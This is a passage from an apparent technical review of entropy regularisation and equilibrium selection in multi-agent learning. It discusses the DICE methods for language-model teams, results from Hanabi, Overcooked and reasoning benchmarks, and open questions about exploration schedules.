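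Entropy did not prepare the agents for unfamiliar partners. When the experimenters replaced the partner's choice with a fixed action 30% of the time, agents trained to be moderately risk-averse kept 60–80% of their return, while ordinary QRE agents and Nash-based agents kept less than 40%. When the experimenters paired agents trained by different methods, QRE agents again did about as well as Nash-based ones. The paper attributes the improvement to risk aversion.

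Risk aversion lowered team returns in the other environment, a stag hunt on a grid. The most risk-averse pairs settled on hare, with returns near 20, while the least risk-averse settled on stag, with returns near 60.

### Language-model agents

Xie and colleagues apply the same idea to teams of language models. They argue that such teams often do no better than one strong model because several ways of working together, such as dividing up a problem or debating it, are each self-consistent, and nothing selects one of them. Their method, published in June 2026, adds an entropy bonus whose weight can differ between agents and situations. One version, DICE-PC, leaves the models unchanged and learns to choose settings such as sampling temperature and tool access. The other, DICE-FT, fine-tunes the models.

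They prove that the regularised equilibrium is unique if the lowest exploration rate exceeds a coupling constant, which plays the same part as κ in the earlier condition for arbitrary games. This constant is zero in zero-sum pairwise games. They describe it as zero in fully cooperative games, but it is positive in their own game of L and R, where the players always receive the same payoff. Cooperative teams are therefore the ones that may need a high T for uniqueness.

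They also prove that the total loss during learning stays bounded. They measure the loss against the regularised equilibrium itself, so the bound doesn't show that this equilibrium is any good. For example, Heads and Tails at T = 1.5 would satisfy the bound with a payoff of zero.

The closest test of the theory uses a text version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. Two language models play without further training, while a small added network learns to choose their high-level actions. Xie and colleagues multiplied all exploration rates by a common factor and ran each setting with five random seeds. They ran a similar sweep in Overcooked, where they scored agents paired with partners from other training runs.

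| Factor | Hanabi score (± standard deviation) | Estimated stability margin | Overcooked score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16.1 ± 0.9 | 0.032 | 106.2 |
| 0.5 | 17.8 ± 0.5 | 0.058 | 109.1 |
| 1 | 18.7 ± 0.4 | 0.074 | 110.6 |
| 2 | 18.0 ± 0.5 | 0.091 | 108.3 |
| 4 | 15.4 ± 0.8 | 0.118 | 103.7 |

As exploration increases, the stability margin (the lowest exploration rate minus the coupling constant) keeps rising, while both scores peak at intermediate exploration rates. More exploration therefore makes the outcome more stable by this measure even after it has begun to make play worse.

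The margins are hard to interpret, so the scores are better evidence. The stated default exploration rates are 0.01 and 0.1, so a margin of 0.074 would require a negative coupling constant. The game would then have a single equilibrium even without exploration, yet Xie and colleagues report a negative margin when they remove the entropy bonus.

The default setting, which explores more where a reference model is less certain, scored 18.7 ± 0.4 in Hanabi (mean ± standard deviation across five seeds). Using a single exploration rate for all situations lowered the score to 17.1 ± 0.6, and removing the bonus lowered it to 14.3 ± 1.2. Results varied most between seeds without the bonus, although five seeds give only a rough estimate of variation.

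Across six reasoning and planning benchmarks, DICE-PC scored 4.3 percentage points above the best prompting method that used models of the same size. DICE-FT scored 8.5 points above the best comparable method for fine-tuning several agents. Much of the gain for DICE-PC has little to do with choosing an equilibrium:

| System | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| One model, one attempt | 76.4 |
| Three agents with fixed settings, one attempt | 78.5 |
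| Three agents with DICE-PC, one attempt | 79.8 |
| Three agents with DICE-PC, best of eight attempts | 81.2 |

Learned coordination accounts for 1.3 points of the 4.8-point difference between the first and last rows, though some of that could come from learning better settings for each model separately. The entropy bonus mattered on the two benchmarks where Xie and colleagues removed it. On AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, removing it lowered the score from 86.3% to 80.9%. Agents with fixed settings, which did not learn to coordinate, scored higher, at 84.0%, with the same number of attempts.

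Xie and colleagues could not check the uniqueness condition for these benchmarks because estimating the coupling constant through a full language model takes too much computation. They instead monitored how far the policies drifted, and they acknowledge that low drift doesn't prove that the equilibrium is unique.

### Advice from theory and evidence from training

The case for exploration is strongest in two-player competitive training, where both theorems and neural-network experiments support it. In other settings, tests have covered only parts of the advice.

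| Setting | Advice from theory | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| Two-player zero-sum | Take small steps with some exploration, then lower T or move the reference policy | Payoff tables, and board games with neural networks |
| Zero-sum with three or more players | Any positive T is enough if the game is built from pairs; otherwise T may have to rise with p | Random payoff tables and small networks |
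| Fully cooperative | Learning settles at any positive T, so use T to choose an outcome and then lower it | Temporary exploration in two-agent payoff tables; constant rates in Overcooked and Hanabi |
| Mixed interests | T above κ/2 guarantees a single outcome, at some cost in payoff | Random payoff tables and small networks |

Advice on exploration schedules is the least tested advice for cooperative training. In theory, slowly lowering T from a high value stops the outcome from depending on the agents' initial strategies, though it may lead to a poor equilibrium. Neither cooperative study above compared such a schedule with a constant rate.

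No one appears to have published a measurement of how the critical exploration rate in deep reinforcement learning depends on the number of players p and the payoff correlation c, either. Chan and colleagues simulated only payoff tables, and Ota and colleagues studied only two-player games. Yamaguchi varied the number of agents but not the exploration schedule. Xie and colleagues reported a stability margin that rose with team size across teams of two, three and five agents, but they did not look for a critical rate at each size. They also describe the Hanabi test as a two-agent game, so it isn't clear what the larger teams were.

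A proper measurement would need a family of games in which the experimenter can change p and c separately. At each setting, the experimenter would have to train at many values of T from many starting policies, and record whether the policies settle and whether they settle in the same place. The scale of T would also need care, because many policy-gradient programs rescale their estimates of how much better one action is than another before adding the entropy bonus. The same entropy coefficient can then correspond to a different T in each game, and even at different times in one training run.
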